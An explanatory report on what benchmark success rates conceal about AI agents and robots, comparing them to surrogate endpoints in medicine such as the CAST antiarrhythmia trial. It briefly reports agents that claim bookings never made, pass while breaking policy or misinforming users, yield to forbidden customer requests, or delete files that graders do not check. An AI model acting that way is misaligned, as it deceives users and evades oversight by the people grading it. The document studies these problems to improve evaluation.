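# What success rates hide about the behaviour of AI agents and robots

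## What a success rate records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer, for example by searching the web, editing a programmer's files or changing records in a company's database. The textbook definition is wider and covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) treats the newer sense as a matter of degree: a system is more of an agent the more complicated its surroundings and goals are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the language model determines the next step. Many recent robots run on a closely related system called a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

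Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, used as a proxy for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, which uses school arithmetic problems, scored by whether the answer matches exactly, as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning.

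An agent's attempt at a task produces a trajectory, which is the full record of what the agent observed, did and wrote (and, for a robot, how it moved). It also leaves the world in a final state, which may not match what the agent wrote. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the database holds a reservation. A grader, which may be a rule, a test suite, a person or another model, decides whether each attempt passed, and the success rate is the share that did.

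### From an attempt to a 0 or a 1

In *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both sums. Yao and colleagues wrote the request so that the shop's rules allow only one correct ending. When the conversation stops, the grader checks whether the database matches the one that would result from returning the bottle and changing nothing else. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives a 0 or a 1, and the grader multiplies the two results.

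Coding benchmarks work much the same way. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real bug report from a Python project, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. The repair passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and none of the others break.

For robots in simulation, someone writes a rule that determines success from positions in the simulator. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one such rule for placing an object on a stand. The object must be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally, and both grippers must have received the command to open. The episode ends as a success the first instant both conditions hold. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robot learning, also counts momentary successes, such as briefly lifting an object, and averages the zeros and ones to get the success rate.

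All these scores are outcome measures, because the grader computes them from the final state or answer. A process measure uses the trajectory. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, reports a yes-or-no score for each case and also a process measure that can't be computed from the final database: the share of attempts in which the agent first tries a consequential action before finishing the required investigation.

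A benchmark's success rate is a surrogate endpoint in the sense used in medicine. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that substitutes in a clinical trial for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", which is the true endpoint. For a benchmark, the true endpoint is work that the user would accept. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate. The standard example is blood pressure. Strokes take years to accumulate, so a trial that measures blood pressure instead can finish sooner with fewer patients. Many trials of many drugs have tied lower systolic pressure to fewer strokes, which justifies the substitution. Other surrogates have failed badly,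 and some drugs that improved them killed patients.

### One attempt or several

The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and two measures account for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work such as customer service, where every customer gets one attempt.

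To estimate pass^k, let the agent attempt each task n times and count its successes, c. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these, C(c,k) contain nothing but successes, so:

pass^k = the mean over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Pass@k is the mean of 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k), by the same reasoning applied to failures.

An agent that attempts three tasks five times each, and passes five, three and one of those attempts, has a success rate of 9 out of 15, or 60%. Each task has ten possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in ten, three and zero of these pairs, so pass^2 is the mean of 1, 0.3 and 0, or about 0.43. Pass@2, which counts pairs with at least one success, is about 0.77. An agent that passes three of five attempts on every task also has a success rate of 60%, but its pass^2 is 0.30 and its pass@2 is 0.90. Its failures are spread evenly across the tasks,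 so a user can't tell beforehand which one will go wrong.

Raising the success rate to the power k gives the probability of k passes in a row only if every task is equally hard for the agent, but tasks in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Anthropic uses this calculation to illustrate the idea, with a 75% success rate giving about a 42% chance of three passes in a row. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One configuration, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a success rate of 34.4%. The calculation would put its pass^5 at about half a percent, but the measured figure was 15.5%, and its pass@5 was 52.9%. So the agent solves some tasks dependably, fails nearly half the tasks even with five tries, and is erratic on the rest.

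Bjarnason and colleagues found that the average score from a single run also varied, by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was chosen. A published gain of two or three points may therefore be luck if each system was run only once. On the hard tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark drawn from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts.

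### Two agents with the same score

In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks and pass 60. Someone then reads all the trajectories, sorts the attempts into four groups, and assigns a value to each group.

| | Value of each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | +1 | 54 | 30 |
| Pass with a rule broken | −1 | 6 | 30 |
| Harmless failure | 0 | 38 | 30 |
| Harmful failure | −5 | 2 | 10 |
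| **Success rate** | | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Total value** | | **38** | **−50** |

Agent A's total is 54 − 6 − 10 = 38. Agent B's is 30 − 30 − 50 = −50, so its owner would be better off leaving the work undone.

The values are arbitrary, but A ranks above B under any values on which a clean pass beats a pass with a rule broken and a harmful failure is worse than a harmless one. The values do affect whether B is worth having. If a pass with a rule broken counts as +0.5 and a harmful failure as −2, B's total rises to 25. Other rankings can depend on the values. An agent C with 60 clean passes, 35 harmless failures and 5 harmful ones would score 35 at −5 per harmful failure and rank below A. At −3, C would score 45 and rank above A, which would score 42.

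A gated success rate, which counts only the attempts that pass the outcome check and every process check, would separate A from B at 54% to 30%, but it would still treat all failures alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows the table's approach and weights violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability figure because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

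Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo are a real pair like A and B. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the two models had roughly equal pass^5 on τ-bench's airline tasks. But on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but each model attempted every task several times, so a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance alone.

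### Three kinds of concealment

**Passes that are not real successes.** The rule for the stand, described above, does not check the object's height or whether it touches the stand. Song and colleagues had a simulated robot carry a computer mouse over the stand and send the open command. The rule returned success on the next simulation step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm in the air. They found this by having a language model compare each task's instruction with its rule's code, stage situations where the two would disagree, and run the original rule on them. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, they confirmed 61 defects. Forty gave credit for unfinished work, such as a bottle that the robot lifted but never shook. The other 21 denied credit for finished work, so a success rate can also be too low.

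How much this matters depends on what the score is used to judge. When Song and colleagues corrected the scoring rules and rescored the same robot runs, at most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the rankings within each benchmark stayed the same. Scores on single tasks could change much more. On a task that asks the robot to click a bell, a policy named X-VLA dropped from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell, while another policy kept all its passes. Low scores can also be unreliable. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports a robot benchmark in which 5 of 200 scenarios register as passed after about 0.3 seconds, so a policy that did nothing would score 2.5%. In software the problem is harder to see, because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers.

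**Different ways of passing.** Agents can actually reach the required final state in different ways. Some spend far more money than others. Kapoor and colleagues found coding agents of similar accuracy whose costs differed by almost two orders of magnitude. The same pass can also be evidence of different abilities. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fixes a bug by understanding it and one that copies the fix from the project's version history submit the same patch, but only the first will be able to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. An agent may also break a rule on the way. Yao and colleagues concede that passing their check may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the shop's policy forbids. An attempt that reaches the required state while breaking a rule or misinforming the user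 is a corrupt success. If the rule was part of what the user asked for, one could also say that the task was not done, so the distinction between a corrupt success and a false pass depends partly on how one reads the request.

**Different ways of failing.** A coding agent's syntax error may take its user a minute to fix, while a deleted branch of the project may take a week to redo, yet both failures score 0. In robotics, *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy that always completes 90% of a task and a policy that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Ignoring partial progress can also mean that more trials are needed to compare policies, and laboratories often test a physical robot only 10 to 60 times. Snyder and colleagues showed that scores with partial credit could establish which of two policies was better with up to 50% fewer trials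 than the best method for yes-or-no scores. A score of zero also gives little indication of what to repair, so *ManipScope* (2026) records which object the robot went for. This distinguishes a robot that misread the instruction from one that chose the right object and then fumbled.

### Why people use binary scores anyway

Most of the researchers cited above know all this and still report success rates, for good reasons. A rule in code can grade thousands of attempts overnight and gives the same result each time. Yao and colleagues put their effort into writing tasks with a single correct ending so that a database comparison could replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are also easier to compare between laboratories than reviewers' impressions are, because a score of 60% means more nearly the same thing in each. Bean and colleagues found that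 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used nothing else.

The −5 in the invented example can't be looked up, so somebody has to choose it, and a developer whose agent does badly will dispute the choice. A success rate also depends on chosen values, +1 for every pass and 0 for every failure, but it is harder to dispute because the choice is left unstated. The pass and fail verdicts can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score was 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive set of tools and prompts around the model.

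There is also a principled case for ignoring the steps an agent took. Anthropic reports that tests requiring particular steps in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not thought of, and it advises grading what the agent produced. Kirgis and colleagues consider a blunter version of this argument, that "a win is a win", and reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use. An agent that took a dangerous step without causing harm may cause harm the next time. The reply is fair, but it holds only if the record of steps does predict later behaviour and someone can grade those steps without introducing errors.

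This report uses the ten cases that follow, which range from heart drugs to robot arms, to examine when a success rate misleads the people who rely on it and whether process measures do any better.

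## Heart drugs that corrected the rhythm and raised deaths

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart muscle and the electrical system that times its beats. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, contracts before it has had time to fill. These beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's electrical activity becomes chaotic and the heart stops pumping. The patient soon dies without an electric shock. It was therefore reasonable to expect that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths.

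Doctors had statistical evidence, as well as a mechanism, linking extra heartbeats to death. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites studies in which heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats died more often, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and the FDA had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm) and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Many doctors also prescribed them to people whose extra beats were doing no obvious harm. The manufacturers estimated that in April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. No trial had yet established whether suppressing extra beats reduced deaths.

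### The trial

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a pilot study with about 500 patients, CAST began enrolling in June 1987. It had 27 centres and a planned total of 4,400 patients, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour with few or no symptoms. Their average age was 61 and 18% were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). On average, the left ventricle pumped out 40% of its blood with each beat, compared with well over half in a healthy heart.

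Before randomising anyone, the investigators openly tried three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to count the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main comparison. Each was randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already counted as a success on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, and belonged to the group that should have benefited if suppression saved lives.

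The investigators published the figures for encainide and flecainide in their *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

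The drugs led to about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The trial's independent safety board reviewed the data on April 11, 1989, and Maloney writes that the result surprised the board. The investigators stopped both drugs before the end of the month. Many doctors were angry that they heard the news from the press at the same time as their patients.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 and 5. Fainting, angina, nonfatal heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so the treatment would have seemed to be working to a doctor who followed a patient's monitor readings and symptoms.

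*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that the manufacturers' data on more than 3,000 patients also showed no indication of this danger. When a patient with a damaged heart dies suddenly, the disease is the obvious explanation, so a placebo group is needed to show that too many patients are dying.

### The third drug

Moricizine had shown no clear excess of deaths by April 1989, but only 272 patients had been in its part of the trial. The investigators continued testing it alone in CAST-II, with design changes described in the paper *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). The new trial enrolled patients sooner after their heart attacks and with weaker hearts, because these patients had more to gain, and it allowed a higher dose. It also added a placebo to the opening stage, in which doctors looked for a dose that worked.

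This last change mattered most, because under the original design every patient took an active drug during the opening stage, which left no comparison group for early deaths. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped this trial early too, partly because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), arrhythmia caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo among patients who entered the long-term phase. That difference could easily be due to chance.

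Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, describe one possible mechanism. All three drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal as it spreads. An arrhythmia can sustain itself when a signal travels round a loop of tissue and returns to its starting point after the cells there have recovered, so that it can excite them again. This requires the loop to be longer than the distance the signal travels while the cells recover. Slowing the signal shortens that distance, so a self-sustaining loop can form more easily. If this is right, the drugs suppressed the triggers of arrhythmias but made the heart more prone to sustaining one. Lane and Tinker say that a later loss of blood supply to the heart and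 a build-up of the drug in the body may also have contributed.

### Who chose the endpoint

Philosophers of medicine have argued about what went wrong before the trial. Jeremy Howick gives the usual explanation, which is that doctors trusted a story about mechanisms. He argues that the body is too complicated for such stories to be reliable, and that doctors should have waited for a randomised trial. Holman (2019), in *Philosophers on drugs*, objects that this explanation leaves out the drug companies. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, sets out Holman's account in detail.

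Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra heartbeats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and the drug companies then held a joint conference to decide whether trials for approval had to count deaths or could count extra beats. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth chaired it and set the agenda with the companies' support. According to Holman, most of the speakers favoured the industry's position, and Morganroth headed off critical discussion when researchers asked for it. The FDA accepted extra beats as the endpoint, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit to patients. The companies published the same studies several times, sent reprints to doctors and paid sympathetic researchers to give seminars. The profession came to regard the question as settled while its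 own experts still disputed it, a result Leefmann calls "manufactured certainty".

If this history is right, as Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument, it explains why a disputed hypothesis became the standard for approving drugs. The faulty inference in Howick's account can't explain that by itself. Industry influence doesn't explain everything either. The mechanism was plausible enough for a government institute to spend years testing it, and the result surprised an independent safety board. Holman could reply that marketing had shaped the board's expectations. Even so, a conference free of company money might have chosen the same endpoint, because the alternative was a trial with thousands of patients. The two explanations are compatible. Faulty reasoning made the surrogate believable, and commercial interest helped put it into use before anyone had established that suppressing extra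 beats saved lives.

### How a surrogate fails

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses diagrams of cause and effect to show several ways a surrogate can fail. In the simplest, the disease causes both the surrogate and the bad outcome, so the two occur together, but changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. For example, smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, but bleaching the fingers would not prevent the cancer. The equivalent in an agent benchmark is a grader that accepts the message "your flight is booked" without checking for a reservation.

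A surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths from the disease to the outcome. A treatment that blocks only that path helps the patient less than the surrogate suggests, or not at all. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes a large trial of the HIV drug zidovudine in people without symptoms. The drug changed their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that falls as the disease advances, but it affected neither the progress of the disease nor deaths. That result would fit a surrogate that lies on one of several paths, or on none. Similarly, a coding agent can make a project's tests pass, which is one requirement of a good repair, but leave code that nobody can maintain.

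A surrogate can also understate a treatment's benefit, because the treatment may help in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival in patients with ventricular arrhythmias after a heart attack, and Maloney notes that this apparently had nothing to do with suppressing extra beats. A doctor who judged them by the heart monitor would have undervalued them. Similarly, a customer service agent that starts asking for confirmation before it cancels an order gets no credit for this from a grader that only compares databases.

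The most dangerous case is a treatment that acts elsewhere in the body, with effects the surrogate does not capture. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, but more of the people who took it died. Unless better cholesterol is itself harmful, the extra deaths must have had another cause. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, was approved in the United States in 1999 and in Europe in 2000 because it lowered blood sugar in short trials. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes how RECORD, a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years, and pooled analyses of other trials showed that adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk. The drug put more patients in hospital with heart failure and may have caused more heart attacks. It came off the European market in 2010. Similarly, an AI agent can make the required change to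 a database but also delete a file that the grader never inspects.

We can't tell from CAST which of these diagrams is right, because the trial measured the drugs' net effect. The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them did no good and the drugs' other effects raised the number of deaths. Or the beats may have been a real cause of death, and suppressing them helped, but the drugs' other effects did more harm. The net effect is enough for a patient deciding whether to take encainide, but someone designing the next drug also needs to know whether extra beats are worth treating at all.

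CAST is also an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but still makes the outcome worse. Patients with fewer extra beats did live longer, and the drugs did reduce extra beats. The mistake was to infer from a comparison between patients that using a drug to reduce a patient's extra beats would help that patient live longer. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) require more than correlation with the outcome. The effect on the surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole net effect on the patient.

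### Blood pressure, and the case for surrogates

Some surrogates, such as blood pressure, meet that standard. Because of the trial evidence on strokes and heart attacks, the maker of a new blood pressure drug only has to show that it lowers blood pressure. Ellenberg concedes that the reduction brings a patient no immediate benefit.

Trials that measure a surrogate instead of survival can be much smaller and shorter. The CAST investigators could tell from a monitor recording whether a drug suppressed extra beats, but to find out whether it saved lives they planned for 4,400 patients and years of work. Ellenberg points out that patients may go without a better treatment while researchers wait for survival data, which is a serious concern in AIDS and cancer. A surrogate can even be more precise than survival when many patients die of something else or switch to other treatments, since both make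 a drug's effect on survival harder to detect.

DeMets and colleagues regard blood pressure as a validated surrogate in trials of blood pressure drugs, but warn that the validation may not hold for a new class of drug, or even for another drug in the same class, if the new drug has unintended effects. Regulators licensed statins because they lowered LDL cholesterol, and statins do prevent deaths, but torcetrapib also lowered LDL and increased deaths. Similarly, a benchmark score that has tracked usefulness for one kind of agent could mislead about another kind that has found new ways to pass.

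### How much surrogates flatter a treatment

Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, call complete failures of a surrogate, like the one in CAST, "relatively rare". They looked for a more common problem, exaggerated treatment effects, in randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. They matched 84 trials that had a surrogate as their main outcome with 101 that used an outcome patients care about, such as survival.

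The main analysis covered the 134 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and used the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio means a larger benefit. The pooled odds ratio was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. After adjustment for differences such as medical area and trial size, the apparent benefit was larger in the surrogate trials by a factor of 1.46 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.04). Surrogate trials also reported positive results more often (62% against 37%).

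This estimate is shaky. The surrogate trials were more often run at a single hospital, and such trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for this as well, the ratio fell to 1.28, and its interval, 0.96 to 1.72, included 1, which means no difference. They also left out trials that, like CAST, had stopped early, so the ratio is weak evidence about how often a surrogate hides serious harm.

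The 1.46 is also hard to interpret because the two groups of trials tested different treatments, so it doesn't compare a drug's effect on a surrogate with the same drug's effect on patients. One explanation Ciani and colleagues offer is that a treatment may have a larger effect on a measurement close to the disease than on survival, which depends on much else. If so, the surrogate trials reported their own results correctly, but anyone who assumes that halving the surrogate halves deaths, including a health service deciding what to pay for, will overestimate the benefit.

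Comparing both endpoints within the same trials would avoid the problem. Ciani and colleagues considered this but decided against it for two reasons. A trial large enough to detect a change in a surrogate is often too small to detect a change in deaths, and existing studies of this kind each covered a single treatment or class of treatments in one disease. Formal tests of a surrogate still depend on such comparisons, pooled over many trials.

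## When a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome

A company that has changed its AI agent can run the new version on a benchmark overnight. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results, takes longer and exposes customers to a version that may be worse. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) sets out when the benchmark alone is enough to justify releasing ("shipping") a change. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats every product change as a clinical trial. The change in the benchmark score is the effect on the surrogate endpoint, and the change an A/B test would measure is the effect on the true endpoint. Medical statisticians have studied the link between such effects since the 1980s.

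### Prentice's conditions

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) required that a test of whether treatments differ on a surrogate endpoint also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. This was stricter than the close correlation that other researchers mainly asked for. Under this definition, whether a measurement qualifies depends on the treatments being compared. Records of how much people smoke might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but not in a trial of a drug to prevent lung cancer.

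Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four conditions for checking the definition:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate helps to predict the true endpoint.
4. For anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment adds no further information about the true endpoint.

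The fourth condition is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the true endpoint, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Two patients with the same surrogate value must have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. For a benchmark, a pass by the new version of an agent must imply the same chance of a good outcome as a pass by the old version, and the same goes for failures.

Prentice shows how hard this is with trials of breast cancer screening, where "advanced" cancer might stand in for death. The definition must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer are equally likely to die whether or not they had been screened. Benchmark designers have a similar difficulty with the pass mark. If it is strict, some of the failures will be usable work, and a new version of the system can change that share. The same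 is true of poor work among the passes if the mark is lenient.

The fourth condition is also nearly impossible to confirm, because a trial that finds no leftover effect of the treatment may simply have been too small. Statisticians tried estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, but Buyse and colleagues calculated it as 134% in two ovarian cancer trials. The second condition is awkward too, since people most want a surrogate when they have no convincing evidence about the true endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) analysed an Alzheimer's drug trial in several reasonable ways, and the width of their confidence intervals varied by a factor of up to 17.

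### How a higher score can go with worse work

In an invented example, a developer updates a customer service agent.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 65% |
| Share of passes that break a rule | 10% | 30% |
| Acceptable results | 54% | 45.5% |

Acceptable results are the passes that break no rule, so the rate of acceptable results is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% for the old version and 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5% for the new one. If the share of passes that break a rule had stayed at 10%, the update would have raised the acceptable rate by 4.5 points, to 58.5%. The rise in that share to 30% lowered the acceptable rate by 13 points, to 45.5%. The new version would have done at least as well as the old one if no more than about 17% of its passes had broken a rule.

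This is a surrogate paradox. In both versions, work that passes is far more likely to be acceptable than work that fails, yet the update increases passes and reduces acceptable work. Prentice's fourth condition fails because 90% of the old version's passes are acceptable, compared with only 70% of the new version's.

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. Fleming and DeMets also described the problems behind two of these questions. One question is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the rule-breaking does here. The other is whether the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else causes both. For example, customers may be happiest after short conversations only because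 simple requests take fewer steps.

VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. Suppose that after an update, an agent completes ten more address changes, which customers could easily have made themselves, but five fewer refunds, which they could not. The success rate rises, and completing a request helps customers on average, but this update harms them overall.

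*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Under each treatment, a higher surrogate value must go with a better outcome. The new treatment must not lower any part of the surrogate's distribution. And at any value of the surrogate, patients on the new treatment must do at least as well as the others. Neither the shift in the surrogate nor the rest of the treatment's effect can then make the outcome worse. But the last condition concerns outcomes under the new treatment, which the surrogate was meant to save researchers from collecting.

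### From patients to trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed evaluating a surrogate across many trials instead of trying to prove from a single trial that it captures the treatment's whole effect. In each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint. They plot one effect against the other, one point per trial, and calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that effects on the surrogate explain. If R² is near 1, researchers running a future trial of the same kind could measure the surrogate and predict the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. The method needs a lot of data. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they split the two largest by hospital to get 50 points.

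Statisticians measure the association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients separately from the association between a treatment's effects on the two across trials, and the results can be very different. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. The first is having no cancer left at surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others. But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% interval 0 to 0.25), so a drug that cleared the cancer in more patients did not predictably lengthen the time they lived without a relapse. The second, survival without a recurrence, was a much better surrogate for survival in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer. Its trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), and using it could roughly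 halve the time to a result.

This is partly because healthier patients tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they take. Doctors also react to the surrogate. They may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose cancer remains, which can cancel the advantage of a drug that clears it more often. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progresses had a trial-level R² of 0.98 for survival when few treatments were available afterwards. In a later analysis, with more trials and more such treatments in use, the R² was 0.46. A benchmark could similarly become worse at predicting outcomes if people became better at repairing an agent's failures.

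*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI models that predict heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. However accurately such a model predicts who will fall ill, its prediction can replace heart failure as the outcome measured in a drug trial only if the drug's effect on heart failure shows up in the recording.

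### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call a test of an AI product valid.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader judges single outputs as people do | Agreement between a model judge and human reviewers |
| Cross-system | The benchmark ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
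| Unit | A new version affects each user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial | Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | Pairs of effects from many past changes |

Most validation work concerns the output or cross-system level, but the decision to ship depends on the trial level, that is, on whether a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome. The unit level corresponds to Prentice's fourth condition. A team usually can't check that condition, because the benchmark scores answers to fixed tasks while the A/B test measures outcomes for people.

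Schultzberg also proves that unit-level and trial-level validity can each hold without the other, by constructing a case of each. For example, a series of product changes might each raise the score by 1 or 2 points. For each change, a coin toss decides whether users with higher scores have better or worse outcomes, and the link is just strong enough that the change's total effect on the outcome is +1 or −1. The new version affects users' outcomes only through their scores, so Prentice's condition holds every time. But a team that knows the gain in the score has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether users benefited.

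Conversely, a score can be a perfect guide to which changes to ship even though Prentice's condition fails. Suppose every change has exactly the same average effect on the outcome as on the score, but each user's score is only a noisy reading of that effect. Knowing which version a user had then helps to predict the outcome even when the score is known, so the condition fails. A score whose meaning reverses on a coin toss is artificial, but the breast cancer trials are a more natural example of a strong association in individuals that predicts almost nothing about treatments.

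A team also can't establish trial-level validity by counting how often a model judge picks the winners of past A/B tests. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a vendor's study of such predictions for web pages, points out that the changed page wins in most published tests. A judge that always prefers the changed page is right about 75 to 85% of the time, but it can't help a team choose between pages.

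### Noise and biased graders

A team that plots its past changes sees estimates of the effects, which contain random error. The errors spread the points out and make the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, then on a large enough set of past changes:

observed R² = reliability of the score effects × reliability of the outcome effects × true R²

Reliability here is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's running example of an imaginary support agent, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the score's reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09, so its reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will see an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and may discard a useful benchmark.

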